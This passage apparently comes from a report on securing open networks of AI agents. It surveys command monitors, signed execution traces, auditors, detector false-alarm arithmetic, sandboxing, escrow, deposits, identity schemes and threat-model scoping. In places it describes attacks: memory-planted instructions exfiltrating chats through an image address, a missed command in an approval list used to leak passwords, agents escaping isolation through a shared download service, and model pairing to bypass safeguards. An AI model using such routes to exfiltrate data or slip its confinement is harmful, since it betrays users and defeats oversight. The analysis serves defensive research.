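An agent has to act to steal, so its actions can reveal that it is malicious even if nothing it says does. Pallakonda and colleagues built a monitor that checks each command before the agent runs it. A small classifier first sorts commands into safe, doubtful and critical in about 4 milliseconds. Critical commands go to a language model, which reads the conversation and decides whether the user's request justifies them.

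The classifier alone caught every attempted upload of login details, but it also flagged 16.35% of the legitimate commands. With the language model as a second stage, the monitor still caught every upload and flagged only 1.73% of the legitimate commands. All the uploads used the same command in different conversations, so the perfect detection rate is little evidence that the monitor would catch other kinds of theft. Even at the lower rate of false alarms, if an honest job takes 40 commands and the errors are independent, about half of all honest jobs would trigger at least one alarm.

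The importer could use such a monitor to detect a backdoor in her own agent, or a hijacking of it, but not to check the seller's agent, because she never sees that agent's commands. When agents with different owners share a job, they need a common record that no single owner can alter.

Laws and colleagues designed such a record for the hop-by-hop network they attacked, and they call it a verified execution trace. Each participant has a private key for signing messages and a public key that lets everyone else check the signatures. A job then proceeds as follows:

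1. The user writes down the task, a task number, a deadline and a list of the agents allowed to work on it, and signs this message.
2. The first agent does its share. It writes a new message with its result, the remaining work and the name of the next agent. It also adds a hash of the user's message, which is a short code that changes if anybody alters the text. It then signs the new message.
3. The next agent receives all the signed messages so far. It checks the signatures and hashes, and whether the task number, deadline and list of agents still match what the user signed. If anything is wrong, it rejects the job.
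4. Each later agent does the same, adding a signed message that contains the hash of the one before.
5. The last agent returns the answer to the user together with the whole chain of messages.

The signatures show who wrote each message, and the hashes show whether anyone has changed, removed or reordered one. In the experiments, these checks caught four of the thirteen attacks while the job was still running, including one that rewrote the user's task. The checks added negligible time compared with the language models' own work.

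The other nine attacks broke no rule of the protocol, since an agent can sign a false answer as easily as a true one. For these, a user who suspects an attack can send the trace to an auditor, which first repeats the checks on the whole chain. The auditor then removes the signatures and hashes and gives a language model a summary of each step, with the task the agent received, the part it kept, its result and the work it passed on. The summary also includes the number of steps and the total time, which help reveal attempts to run up costs. The model classifies an agent as malicious and outputs an explanation.

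How precisely the auditor can assign blame depends on the evidence. If an agent signed a message with a changed deadline, the auditor can blame that agent alone. If one agent rejects another's message, saying its signature is bad, the auditor has to suspect both, because the sender may have sent a faulty message or the receiver may be lying. The loyal lieutenant in Lamport's problem faces the same uncertainty.

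### What the 98% result means

Averaged over the thirteen attacks, the malicious agent was among those blamed in 98% of cases. In the four attacks that the checks caught during the job, an innocent agent was blamed as well. Laws and colleagues count each of these as half right when measuring precision, which averages 83%. The auditor did worst on false intermediate results, where it named the right agent 83% of the time, and on agents that always passed work to the least capable partner, where it did so 92% of the time. On seven of the attacks, the auditor identified the culprit 64% of the time with a prompt written for finding honest mistakes, compared with 96% with the researchers' own prompt.

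Laws and colleagues report no false-alarm rate for the auditor, and their experiment could not have produced one. They told the auditor, a language model, that exactly one agent was an adversary and instructed it to name one even if none was obviously malicious. It would therefore accuse an innocent agent whenever the whole team was honest. The researchers intend the auditor for cases where the user already suspects an attack, but an honest team's failures can also raise suspicion. Their gpt-6.1-sol teams failed 9% of tasks with no attacker present. If malicious agents spoiled another 1% of tasks and users requested an audit after every wrong answer, about nine audits in ten would blame an innocent agent.

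The tests and proofs also leave out several kinds of attack. Laws and colleagues assume that malicious agents don't collude, that users are honest, that everyone can trust the auditor and that each key belongs to a known identity. An attacker who runs many agents violates the assumption about collusion, and known identities are hard to guarantee where anyone can register under several names. *Early Detection of Distributed Backdoors in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes an attack that divides a harmful program among several agents so that none ever holds all of it. An auditor that must name a single culprit is poorly suited to this kind of attack, even with the whole trace.

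The trace also contains only what agents send each other. In the experiments on data theft, the malicious agent had to ask other agents for their stored tasks, and the requests appeared in the trace. The importer's bookkeeper does not have to ask, because her agent sends it the invoices as part of the job. If it keeps a copy, the trace will look the same as one from an honest audit.

### When malicious agents are rare

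Even a detector with a known and fairly low false-alarm rate can flag more honest agents than malicious ones. In a network of 10,000 agents, of which 1% are malicious, a detector that catches 90% of the malicious agents and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones would flag 90 malicious agents and 495 honest ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Honest | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |

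Only 90 of the 585 flagged agents are malicious, or about 15%. In general, if p is the share of agents that are malicious, h the share of those that the detector catches and f the share of honest agents that it wrongly flags, then

share of flagged agents that are malicious = p × h / (p × h + (1 − p) × f).

When malicious agents are rare (small p), the share of flagged agents that are malicious depends heavily on the false-alarm rate, f. Catching all 100 malicious agents instead of 90 would raise that share only from 15% to 17%, whereas cutting false alarms from 5% to 0.1% would raise it to 90%.

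Laboratory tests can hide this problem because they usually include many attackers. In Pi and colleagues' data, about 18% of all conversations were malicious, and 90% of the conversations flagged by the scoring detector were malicious. With the same error rates on a network where only 1% of conversations are malicious, 29% of the flagged conversations would be malicious.

If the network in the example automatically excluded every flagged agent, it would remove more than five honest agents for each malicious one, and ten malicious agents would remain. Exclusion would also hurt the honest agents more, because an honest bookkeeper loses the record that brought in customers, while a swindler can return under a new name. Rivals might also try to get an honest agent flagged, as the red-teamers on Microsoft's platform got other agents to turn on an innocent one.

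A second check would help if its errors were independent of the first check's errors. With the same error rates, 81 malicious and about 25 honest agents would fail both checks, so roughly three quarters of the accusations would be correct. But two detectors that read the same conversation may well make the same mistakes. An alarm from either is a good reason to look more closely at an agent or to hold back a payment, but it is weak grounds for expelling the agent without further evidence.

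Automatic exclusion is easier to justify when the evidence is cryptographic. In Laws and colleagues' protocol, an honest agent never signs two different messages for the same step of a job. If the auditor holds two such messages, somebody has used the agent's key to break the rules. The chance of a false alarm is negligible unless someone has stolen the key. The network could then suspend the agent at once, although its owner might still show that an outsider had hijacked it.

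## Which rules of a network limit the damage?

Every detector misses some malicious agents, so a network also needs rules that limit what an undetected one can take. The importer can restrict her own agent, a directory's operator can ask who is behind each new agent, and a marketplace can control how money and work are exchanged. Each rule stops some attacks but not others, and causes honest users expense, delay or inconvenience.

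### Least permission

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers from Google, NVIDIA, three American universities and elsewhere, argues that developers should treat an agent's language model as an untrusted component. Phones already treat apps this way. Android, for example, blocks an app's access to other apps' files instead of trusting it to leave them alone. The equivalent for an agent is a reference monitor, ordinary software that checks every action the model requests against a written policy. A deceived model can still request a harmful action, but the monitor blocks any action the policy forbids, whether the request comes from a hijacking, a backdoor or a mistake.

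Under the principle of least privilege, the policy grants only the permissions the task needs. The importer's policy could let her agent read last year's invoices, send them to one bookkeeper and pay up to $60. If the agent followed hidden text in an invoice and tried to send out her payroll records, the monitor would block it. But the policy would not stop the original fraud, because she wanted her agent to hire a bookkeeper, pay $40 and send the invoices.

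Somebody also has to write the policy. An app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions once, but the permissions an agent needs change with every request and often during the work. The policy has to allow enough for the agent to finish the job without allowing so much that it protects little. A language model could draft the policy from the importer's request, but nobody can yet prove that the draft matches what the user meant.

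The agent could ask her whenever it needs more access. But *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, warns that people may click through such requests without reading them, which creates only the illusion of oversight. The brief also notes that permissions that expire after each task are inconvenient for recurring work, such as updating a calendar every day.

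### Separating instructions from data

Computer engineers have long kept commands apart from data. A processor can mark a region of memory as writable or executable but not both, so an intruder who writes something into memory cannot simply make the processor run it. A language model receives commands and data as a single stream of text. Developers have trained models to ignore instructions in passages marked as data, but *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* reports that persistent attackers have consistently found ways around this training, and conjectures that they always will.

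A system called CaMeL enforces the separation outside the model. According to the Frontier Model Forum, it turns the user's command into a program in a restricted language. A special interpreter runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from and applies the security rules, so text in a supplier's invoice cannot silently replace the importer's command.

Separating instructions from data blocks many prompt injections but not false facts. An agent that treats "the other appointment has been cancelled" purely as data may still believe it. An attacker can also supply a wrong account number, which the agent then uses in a payment it was supposed to make. Strict separation also makes agents less useful, because they often need to follow instructions they find during a task, such as a manual for an unfamiliar service.

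### Controlling where information goes

A permission determines whether an agent may open a file, but not what it may do with the contents. Information-flow control labels each piece of data and keeps the label on it as it moves. The importer could label her suppliers' bank details and forbid her agent to send anything with that label to an outsider. A controlled exception, called declassification, could release the invoice numbers, dates and amounts, which are most of what a bookkeeper needs to find double payments.

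This rule would have reduced the harm in the invoice fraud, because the seller would not have received the bank details and so could not have kept them. It would not protect information the seller did receive, since the importer's monitor has no control over the seller's computers.

Such labels are hard to use with language models because the models mix their inputs. If an agent reads an email, a contract and a bank statement before it writes a reply, the system has to assume the reply contains information from all three. After a few steps, almost everything carries every label and the agent can't send anything. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests measuring how much each input influenced the output, for example by removing one and seeing what changes, but presents this as a research problem.

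A cruder rule, which requires no labels, is that no agent should have all three parts of what security specialists call the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate with outsiders. The Frontier Model Forum reports a proposal for this rule. The importer's agent needs all three to hire a stranger, so she would have to divide the work between two agents. One could prepare a copy of the invoices without bank details, and the other could deal with bookkeepers and see only that copy.

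### Eleven attacks on real products

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* examines eleven attacks that security specialists demonstrated on products such as ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Claude Code, and records which security principles the product violated in each case.

| Principle | What went wrong | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Secure information flow | Data moved where it should not have gone | 11 |
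| Least privilege | The agent could do more than its task required | 6 |
| Complete mediation | Some requests or inputs escaped a proper check | 3 |
| Tamper resistance | An outsider changed something the system trusted | 2 |
| Human weak link | The design did not allow for human error | 2 |

In one case, a malicious document or website planted instructions in the memory of ChatGPT's Mac app. The app then sent the user's later conversations to the attacker by hiding them in the address of an invisible image. In another, Claude Code asked for approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown addresses, but its developers had overlooked a common one that tests network connections. That single error in the policy was enough that an attacker could leak passwords.

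The counts depend on judgement. The paper's table does not mark the ChatGPT attack as a violation of least privilege, although the text describes it as one. The researchers also chose the attacks themselves, and most involved stealing data, so it is unsurprising that information flow comes first. They "postulate" that their three mechanisms would eliminate a large share of the attacks, but they did not add the missing protections to the products and repeat the attacks. All eleven attacks turn an honest agent against its user, and none involves a paid seller who cheats.

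Sceptics object that a capable agent will find a way out of any confinement, as OpenAI's agents did before they broke into Hugging Face. Those agents could not connect to the internet directly, but they got a shared service for downloading software to make outside requests for them. They also used it to pass messages between runs that were supposed to be isolated. The researchers reply that this was a failure to cover every route, not proof that confinement cannot work. Their account fits the incident, but it would also fit almost any other escape. Their stronger point is that if the monitor works correctly, improving a policy by removing a permission never allows something the old policy blocked, whereas retraining a model offers no such assurance.

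### An accountable owner

Restrictions on the importer's agent do not identify the seller. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind proposal for markets of AI agents, would give each agent an unforgeable identifier in a central directory. The directory would link each identifier to the verified legal identity of the agent's owner, including for agents created by other agents.

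An expelled swindler would then need a new legal identity, not just a free new name, to return, and a cheated importer would know whom to sue. But criminals can steal identities or hide behind shell companies, and suing a seller abroad may cost more than the loss. A hijacked agent would also carry its honest owner's identity.

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), another Google DeepMind paper, discusses a weaker requirement called proof of personhood, which shows that a distinct human being is behind an account without necessarily revealing who. Among existing schemes, BrightID relies on a person's connections to people it has already verified, while Worldcoin scans irises. A swindler with twenty agents would then need nineteen other people to lend their identities, so outvoting honest agents would become harder. But the importer would still have nobody to sue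 if the swindler's identity stayed hidden.

The same paper proposes verifiable credentials, which are signed statements about an agent. A marketplace could certify that a bookkeeper completed a job, and later customers could check the signature. The bookkeeper then couldn't forge a record, but it could still earn a real one by selling to its owner's other accounts. Customers would also have to trust whoever issued the credential.

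### Signed delegation

Under signed delegation, the principal signs a statement of the agent's authority, and others check it before they deal with the agent. They need this statement because an owner's name does not show what the owner allowed the agent to do. In November 2026, the World Bank specialist Marie Eichholtzer said the statement should name the principal, the person granting the authority, and the agent, as Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do* reports. She said it should also list the permitted acts and their limits, and indicate whether the authority is still valid and whether the agent may pass it on.

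The importer could authorise her agent to spend up to $60 on an audit before Friday and forbid it to pass on this authority. An attacker who hijacked the agent could not then commit her to paying $600. The false auditors on Microsoft's platform would also have failed if their victims had demanded a signed statement from the platform's operator. But such delegation doesn't prevent bad decisions within the limits, such as paying an invented $8 fee. The spending limit also blocks an honest job that turns out to cost $65.

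### Privacy and competition

If every agent carried its owner's legal name, sellers and directories could record what each person buys, how much they will pay and whom they consult. To prevent this, Tomašev and colleagues propose zero-knowledge proofs, which cryptographically prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. The importer's agent could prove that it can afford a $40 audit without revealing its $60 budget, which the seller might otherwise try to charge. It could also use a fresh proof each time, so observers could not easily connect her purchases.

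But preventing anyone from connecting two dealings also prevents them from connecting two frauds. One compromise would be a registry that records every owner but discloses a name only after a finding of fraud, though users would have to trust the registry. Cryptography also doesn't stop an agent from revealing private information in conversation, as the professor's agent did with his schedule.

One objection is that these rules harm competition, because identity checks and certificates burden small firms most and whoever runs the directory can shut out rivals. *Distributional AGI Safety* warns that powerful interests could capture a central enforcement system and disable it or use it as a weapon. To protect smaller firms, it proposes adjusting disclosure rules to a firm's size and letting licensed private auditors compete. *Virtual Agent Economies* calls for open standards and for identifiers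 that owners can move between platforms without a central authority. These measures help only if marketplaces accept them, because a portable identifier is of little use if the largest marketplace recognises only its own identifiers.

The two proposals also conflict, because one relies on a central directory and the other recommends identifiers that no central authority controls. Douceur's proofs imply that a network without any authority over identities cannot guarantee that each owner has only one. A network therefore has to give up some openness to get accountability. It could limit this loss by requiring full identification only for jobs in which a theft would do serious harm.

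### Identity standards in 2026

Much of the work on these rules was still at an early stage in late 2026. In February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. NIST (2026) invited comments until 2 April on how to identify, authorise and audit agents. It received more than 600 comments, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*.

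NIST published ten design principles on 27 October. Under these principles, every agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and minimal, temporary and revocable access. It should leave a record that it cannot alter. NIST acknowledged that current standards and technology do not yet satisfy all ten principles, and it had yet to demonstrate them in practice or publish detailed guidance.

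Eichholtzer rated existing public infrastructure as strong at confirming the identity of the person who approves an action, partial at showing whom an agent acts for, and weak at proving that somebody may represent a company. She described the means of checking that a particular action is within an agent's authority as "to be built". A seller would need this last check before accepting the importer's order.

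China has announced a national standard for connecting agents that includes a common identity framework, and Estonia plans to give agents digital identities, according to Biometric Update's *‘Age of agentics’ prompts flurry of tools for governance, accountability*. If each country builds a separate system, a foreign customer's agent may not recognize a bookkeeper's credentials.

Contract, product liability and agency law also give only partial guidance when an agent causes harm, according to *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem* (Tang and Saadé, 2026). The payments lawyer Judie Rinearson said at an industry conference that buyers' current protection against fraudulent purchases by agents comes from credit card rules (Biometric Update, *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*). An importer who pays from a blockchain wallet may have no such protection.

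### Escrow

In escrow, a third party holds the payment until the seller has delivered. The importer would pay the $40 to the escrow service, which would release it only if the audit from the seller's agent met the agreed conditions. This prevents a seller from taking the money and disappearing. It also protects the specialist who checks the foreign invoices, if the seller's agent has to deposit the promised $10 before the work starts.

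Ordinary software cannot judge the quality of an audit, so Tomašev and colleagues suggest in *Distributional AGI Safety* that an AI judge compare the result with the contract. They add that independent bodies should provide these judges and that the judges need protection from manipulation, since a dishonest seller has an incentive to write text that sways them.

Fraud can still be profitable even with a good judge. If a made-up audit costs almost nothing to produce and the judge accepts one in ten, a dishonest seller earns an average of $4 per attempt. Escrow also doesn't protect the documents, because the seller may deliver a perfect audit and keep a copy of the bank details. Honest sellers wait longer for their money, and somebody has to pay the judge. Even a cheap automated review could cost more than a purchase of less than a cent.

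### Deposits

A deposit can make fraud unprofitable when escrow alone does not. *Distributional AGI Safety* proposes requiring an agent to place a bond in escrow before it accepts tasks with serious consequences. The agent loses the bond if an independent AI overseer finds that it acted maliciously or negligently.

Suppose a thief gains g if nobody notices the theft, and loses both g and the deposit D if somebody does. If the probability of detection is p, the thief's average profit is

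(1 − p) × g − p × D.

Theft therefore fails to pay when

D > g × (1 − p) / p.

If g is $100, the deposit has to exceed $100 when the network detects half of all thefts, and $900 when it detects a tenth. The fake audits in the escrow example bring in $40 each and the judge catches 90% of them, so a deposit of $4.50 would be enough.

Honest agents also lose deposits when the overseer makes a mistake. If this happens with probability q, an honest agent loses q × D per job on average. For a theft worth $100, the figures are:

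| Thefts detected | Deposit must exceed | Honest agent's average loss if q is 1% | Honest agent's average loss if q is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $11 | $0.11 | $0.56 |
| 50% | $100 | $1 | $5 |
| 10% | $900 | $9 | $45 |

In the worst case in the table, an honest bookkeeper would lose more in wrongful penalties than the $40 it earns for the audit. Large deposits therefore work only if detection is accurate.

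Wrongful penalties also weaken the deterrent. The condition above compares theft with earning nothing, but an agent that works honestly still risks its deposit. For honest work to pay better than theft, the deposit has to exceed

g × (1 − p) / (p − q).

If the network detects 10% of thefts but also wrongly punishes 5% of honest agents, the deposit has to exceed $1,800 to deter theft, up from $900 with no wrongful punishments. If it punishes honest agents as often as thieves, no deposit will deter theft.

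Who receives a forfeited deposit also matters. *Distributional AGI Safety* mentions the harmed party or an insurance pool. If the deposit goes to the buyer, a dishonest buyer can profit from a false complaint. Sending it to a pool removes that incentive, but the victim may get nothing directly.

Deposits work badly against data theft. The importer may not learn for months that somebody copied the bank details, and may never find out who did it, so p is close to zero and the necessary deposit is enormous. The network would also have to hold the money until then. At 8% interest, tying up $900 for three months costs $18, nearly half the price of the audit. A large company could afford this more easily than a new bookkeeper, so deposits raise the competition problem again. A saboteur may also be willing to lose the deposit to carry out the attack.

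### Limits on speed and length

Rate limits can stop some attacks that depend on volume by restricting how often an agent may act or how many others it may contact. An attack that succeeds in 40% of contacts grows if each hijacked agent reaches five others, but with a limit of two, each produces an average of 0.8 new victims and the attack dies out.

However, an attacker with fifty names gets fifty allowances unless the limit applies to the owner, which requires accountable identities. Directories and agents that hand out jobs also need thousands of contacts, so the network would have to exempt them from the limit, and these are the agents that an attacker would most like to hijack.

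A hop limit restricts how many times agents may pass on a task. A limit of six would have cut short the attack in which an agent kept asking for the task back. Each honest agent could count the signed messages in the execution trace and return the task once the count reached the limit. A hop limit doesn't stop an agent from padding the task with text, so the user also needs a cap on total cost. Both limits would cut off some difficult but legitimate tasks.

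*Distributional AGI Safety* also suggests a tiny tax on each interaction to discourage spam and prolonged haggling. At one cent per message, the two polite agents that exchanged 162 messages about a meeting would have paid $1.62. The paper's circuit breakers would slow or halt trading when activity suddenly rises. They could contain a fast-spreading attack but would miss slow theft, and a saboteur might trigger one to stop everyone's business. Tomašev and colleagues would keep some of the triggers secret because they expect agents to learn to stay just below fixed thresholds.

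### Insulation from outside systems

Insulating the agents' market limits how far the damage can spread beyond it. Tomašev and colleagues use the term "sandbox economy" for a set of markets where agents trade with one another, and call it permeable to the extent that events inside affect the outside economy. Agents might pay with a separate currency, which people exchange for ordinary money at supervised points. If the importer put $60 into such a market, her agent could not lose more than that. Automated overseers could also freeze a suspicious payment before the money left the market.

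*Distributional AGI Safety* also proposes controls on information. Agents would reach outside data only through approved connections, and people would check important outputs before they took effect. This could protect the bank details if the seller's agent had to work inside the market and only the finished audit could leave. But the seller would then have to let the market's operator run its agent, which many companies would refuse. These controls also don't help a buyer who loses $40 inside the market.

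Insulating a market of AI agents from the ordinary economy makes it less useful, because agents are valuable for what they can do outside the market. Tomašev and colleagues call this the leakage problem. They doubt that people could check outputs fast enough once large numbers of agents are acting. No single participant can decide how permeable the market is, and Tomašev and colleagues expect agents to end up trading in the ordinary economy unless companies and governments agree on something else.

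### Which rules researchers have tested

The best evidence supports some of the limits on the victim's side. When Zhang and colleagues confined OpenClaw's tools to a temporary workspace, their self-spreading attack failed in every trial. This was one attack on one product, but it shows that a restriction outside the model can work even when the model is easy to fool.

The execution trace of Laws and colleagues includes a limited form of signed authority, and its automatic checks stopped four of their thirteen attacks. The action limits on Microsoft's platform eventually ended the relay game and capped the cost, but they did not prevent data theft. Nobody can say how much the limits helped, because there was no comparable platform without them.

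The two Google DeepMind papers propose versions of accountable identity, AI-judged escrow, deposits, interaction taxes, circuit breakers and insulation, but report no experiments on them. *Virtual Agent Economies* recommends supervised pilots with narrow purposes, such as managing a university campus's energy supply. The deposit condition is arithmetic, and its usefulness depends on values of p and q that nobody has measured in an open market.

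Testing each rule separately would also not show how well the rules work together. *Distributional AGI Safety* relies on many layers of defence and assumes that they mostly fail for different reasons. But escrow, deposits and reputation could all depend on the same AI judge. An attacker who learned to fool that judge would collect the payment, keep the deposit and earn a good rating for the same fraud.

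## How should a threat model for an open network be scoped?

Escrow, deposits and execution traces stop some attackers but not others, so a test result means little unless the testers specify which attacker they assumed. A threat model for an open network needs ten entries: the assets; the system boundary; the number of malicious agents; their origin, goal, knowledge, permitted actions, ability to adapt and budget; and a list of what the model excludes. A careless choice in any of these can make a defence look better than it is.

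### What to protect, and where the system ends

A threat model's assets are the things whose loss counts as harm. If an importer buying through escrow listed only her money as an asset, the escrow could pass every test while the seller copied her bank details. Laws and colleagues treat correct answers, reasonable speed and cost, and private data as separate assets. An attacker may inflate the bill without making the answer wrong, so a defence judged only on correct answers would appear to have stopped the attack.

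The system boundary determines which agents, software, people and connections a security claim covers. A narrow boundary can exclude the interactions that make an attack work. Microsoft describes Claude Sonnet 4.5 as nearly immune to prompt injection in its simulated marketplace, but reports that GPT-5 struggled on a network where agents messaged one another. These tests used different models and attacks, so the network may not explain the whole difference.

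In a more controlled comparison, *ACIArena* kept the connections between agents the same and changed only the agents' roles. One attack went from succeeding almost every time to mostly failing. *ACIArena* also found that defences developed in simplified settings often failed in more realistic ones and sometimes made attacks worse.

The threat model's scope also includes assumptions about the connections between agents. Laws and colleagues prove that when a job misses its deadline, at least one of the two agents at the point where it stopped is malicious. The proof requires that every message between honest agents arrives and that their clocks roughly agree. Applying this rule during an ordinary network outage could put the blame on two honest agents.

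### Describing the attacker

The origin entry records whether an operator instructed the agent, trained it, or lost control of it to an outsider. In tests by Nöther and colleagues, a malicious agent inside the group was much more effective than prompt injections that arrived through the user's request or a tool. A defence tested only against prompt injections may therefore have faced a weaker attack than the network will face.

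An attacker's goal needs an exact definition of success. Nöther and colleagues compared two automatic scoring methods with human judgement on 100 runs. A keyword search of the agents' actions matched the human verdict 98% of the time, and a language model used as a judge matched it 80% of the time. The model often marked attacks as failures when they had succeeded in a slightly different form, such as a message requesting payment information instead of credit card details. Scoring a defence with such a judge would count some successful attacks as blocked.

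Some defences pass a test because the attacker doesn't know how they work. The attackers in *ACIArena* cannot see the system's internal workflow, a reasonable assumption for an outsider attacking a company's private team of agents. An open network has to publish many of its rules so that strangers can join, and an attacker can learn more by registering as a customer. It is safer to assume that the attacker knows everything except secret keys and other parties' private data.

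The permitted actions can also make a test too easy. Nöther and colleagues left out cases where the malicious agent could carry out the harmful action itself, because such attacks are trivial. This exclusion makes sense in a study of manipulation, but on an open network an attacker can apply for the job that gives it the access it needs.

The threat model's entry for number should cover models as well as accounts. Schroeder de Witt describes an experiment by Jones and colleagues on writing code with security holes. They combined Claude 3 Opus, which was capable but had strict safeguards, with a weaker Llama 2 model that no longer refused harmful requests. The pair succeeded 43% of the time, compared with less than 3% for either model alone, so testing each model separately would have suggested that both were fairly safe.

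*ACIArena* assumes a single malicious agent and justifies this by Byzantine fault tolerance, since too large a share of malicious agents would break the system's guarantees. But that limit only describes what a defence can withstand, and an attacker may register enough accounts to exceed it.

An attacker who can adapt will respond to the defence. Schroeder de Witt discusses security games, in which the defender commits to a strategy first and the attacker then chooses the best reply. Pita and colleagues (2008) described a system based on this idea that Los Angeles International Airport has used. In tests of AI agents, the attack often comes before the defence. For example, the auditor that Laws and colleagues built examined records of attacks on a system without defences, so its 98% success rate is weak evidence of how well it would detect attackers who expect an audit. Baek, Abuadbba and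 colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, also found that few of the studies they reviewed tested defences against attackers who adapt.

The attacker's budget covers money, time, computing power and attempts. An attack that works 2% of the time looks harmless if the test allows one attempt, but an attacker with 100 independent attempts has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. The budget also needs an upper limit, because an attacker with unlimited money could buy most of the accounts on the network and no defence would pass the test.

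Finally, the threat model should list what it leaves out, or readers may assume protection that nobody tested. Laws and colleagues exclude attacks on model weights, physical infrastructure and users, so readers can judge whether the results apply to their own network. The test should also measure how a defence affects honest users, because otherwise a defence that blocked every message would get a perfect score. *ACIArena*, for example, measures how many ordinary tasks a system completes with and without an attack.

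### Four published attackers

Four of the main studies of malicious agents make quite different assumptions.

| | Laws and colleagues | *ACIArena* | BAD-ACTS | Microsoft's red team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Malicious on joining, or hijacked later | Somebody injects text into an agent's inputs, profile or messages | An instructed member of the group | People working through accounts and other agents |
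| Goal | Wrong answers, higher costs or private data | Unwanted actions, failed tasks or private data | One chosen harmful action by another agent | Private data, a smear or a spreading message |
| Knowledge | The task, advertised skills and work that reaches it | No view of the internal workflow or the model's gradients | Its own role and the chosen action | No stated limit |
| Actions | Any message, refusal or delay, but no forged messages | Injected text, including changes to messages in transit | Messages sent while keeping its normal role | Registering accounts and persuading agents |
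| Number | Several possible, but no collusion | One | One at a time | Up to three cooperating accounts in the false audit |
| Adaptation | May change with the situation, but the audited attacks faced no defence | Attack texts improved over several rounds before the test | Can respond during a run of up to 50 turns | People planned the attacks and varied wording and timing |

A claim that a defence "stops malicious agents" could refer to any of these attackers. Laws and colleagues come closest to an open network in having agents with independent owners. Only Microsoft's attacker coordinates several accounts, but Microsoft Research does not report how often the attacks succeeded. A marketplace whose threat model includes both independent owners and collusion therefore could not take a success rate from any of the four.

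It matters whether a threat model lets the attacker tamper with messages in transit. A signature on each message would expose the altered messages in *ACIArena*, but it would not expose a false message signed by the agent that sent it. Laws and colleagues assume that messages can't be forged, so their results concern agents that send false messages under their own names. None of the four threat models specifies how much money the attacker can spend, so it is hard to tell which attacks a thief would find worthwhile.

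### What lists of threats include

A list of known threats helps the writers of a threat model notice threats they have missed. Specialists have long used general methods for this, such as STRIDE for security and LINDDUN for privacy. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, offers MAESTRO, a method for finding weaknesses in each layer of an agent and in how the layers interact. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, uses this layered approach in its *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (2025).

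In *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide*, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025) propose seventeen additions, of which they consider ten absent from the guide and seven partly covered. Many need no attacker. In goal drift, for example, a task changes slightly each time one agent passes it to another. Others describe an agent that sways its partners with a confident tone, or agents that approve each other's work to raise their scores. The examples mostly involve planners, workers and checkers inside one organised system.

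Schroeder de Witt's own list, which is explicitly incomplete, has eleven entries, including secret collusion, large coordinated attacks, cascades, and the exploitation of partners who have less data or computing power. It extends beyond single systems to markets and public debate, where many small manipulations might add up to a serious harm. Both lists include hidden coordination and attacks that combine several models, but they share an author, so the overlap is not independent confirmation.

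Baek and colleagues reviewed 66 studies and classified threats by the part of the system affected, the boundary the attack crosses, the security property it violates, and the type of system in which researchers tested it. The last category separates threats that researchers have tested from those they have only described. They looked closely at 22 studies with public materials and 11 benchmarks, and found that most evidence concerned attacks on single agents through prompts, memory and tools. They found less evidence on complex groups of agents, long-running attacks and harm to whole systems. They caution that these findings describe the studies they selected, not all research.

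All three works point out that testing agents one at a time misses harm that arises between them. But they sort threats mainly by what goes wrong, not by who causes it. The importer's loss would get the same labels under Baek and colleagues' four dimensions whether the seller's agent was malicious, hijacked or misaligned. The works also contain little about ordinary fraud between strangers. The closest entry in the proposed OWASP additions describes an agent that overstates its success to a partner, usually to protect its own score.

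A more serious gap is in the coverage of agents trained to be malicious. Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt include backdoors that let copies of a model coordinate secretly, and Schroeder de Witt's list covers backdoors and opponent shaping. Baek and colleagues left out studies of poisoned training data unless the attack involved something specific to agents. None of the three has a separate class for agents whose operators trained them by rewarding them for cheating customers, although the bargaining experiments with Qwen3-8B showed that such training is cheap and can be effective.

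Leaving out trained attackers matters because an attacker that is only instructed to be malicious is no better at cheating than an ordinary model, and may refuse some requests. A defence that withstands it could fail against a model that has practised on thousands of simulated victims. Nöther and colleagues instructed their attackers, but they also released 699 further harmful actions that researchers can use to train attackers and defences. Until someone compares instructed and trained attackers, a threat model should state that its attacker was only instructed.

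A longer list might not fix this. In *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) scored sixteen security frameworks against 193 threats, derived from about 1,700 suggestions by a generative AI model. They report 65.3% coverage overall for an OWASP framework, but also say that no framework covers a majority of any category. An overall average of 65.3% would normally require at least one category above half, so either the two claims rely on different measures or one is wrong.

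### Does a hijacked agent need a separate model?

Laws and colleagues use one attacker model for agents that are malicious when they join and agents that an outsider takes over later. The victim receives the same false invoice in both cases, and a filter cannot determine from the invoice who wrote the agent's instructions. Separate models would double the number of tests without changing what the victim sees. They might also encourage network operators to guess at motives when they should be stopping a payment.

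The argument against treating hijacked and malicious agents alike is that they call for different defenses. Only a hijacked agent has an honest owner who will act on a warning, so a network that relied on alerting owners would do well in a test with hijacked agents and fail against malicious ones. Deposits can deter a swindler who would lose his own money, but a hijacker risks only the victim's deposit.

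Repair can also take longer than a simple model assumes. In *When Child Inherits*, Cai, Zhang and Hei (2026) studied agents that create helpers, called subagents, and pass their memory on to them. In a standard installation of OpenClaw, a hijacked agent could pass on malicious instructions with its memory. Later changes to the first agent's memory did not necessarily reach the subagents, so an owner who cleaned only the first agent might leave the attack running. They also found that a subagent could shut down another subagent without proper authority. They confirmed the weaknesses with models from five other companies, which suggests that the software around the model is the cause.

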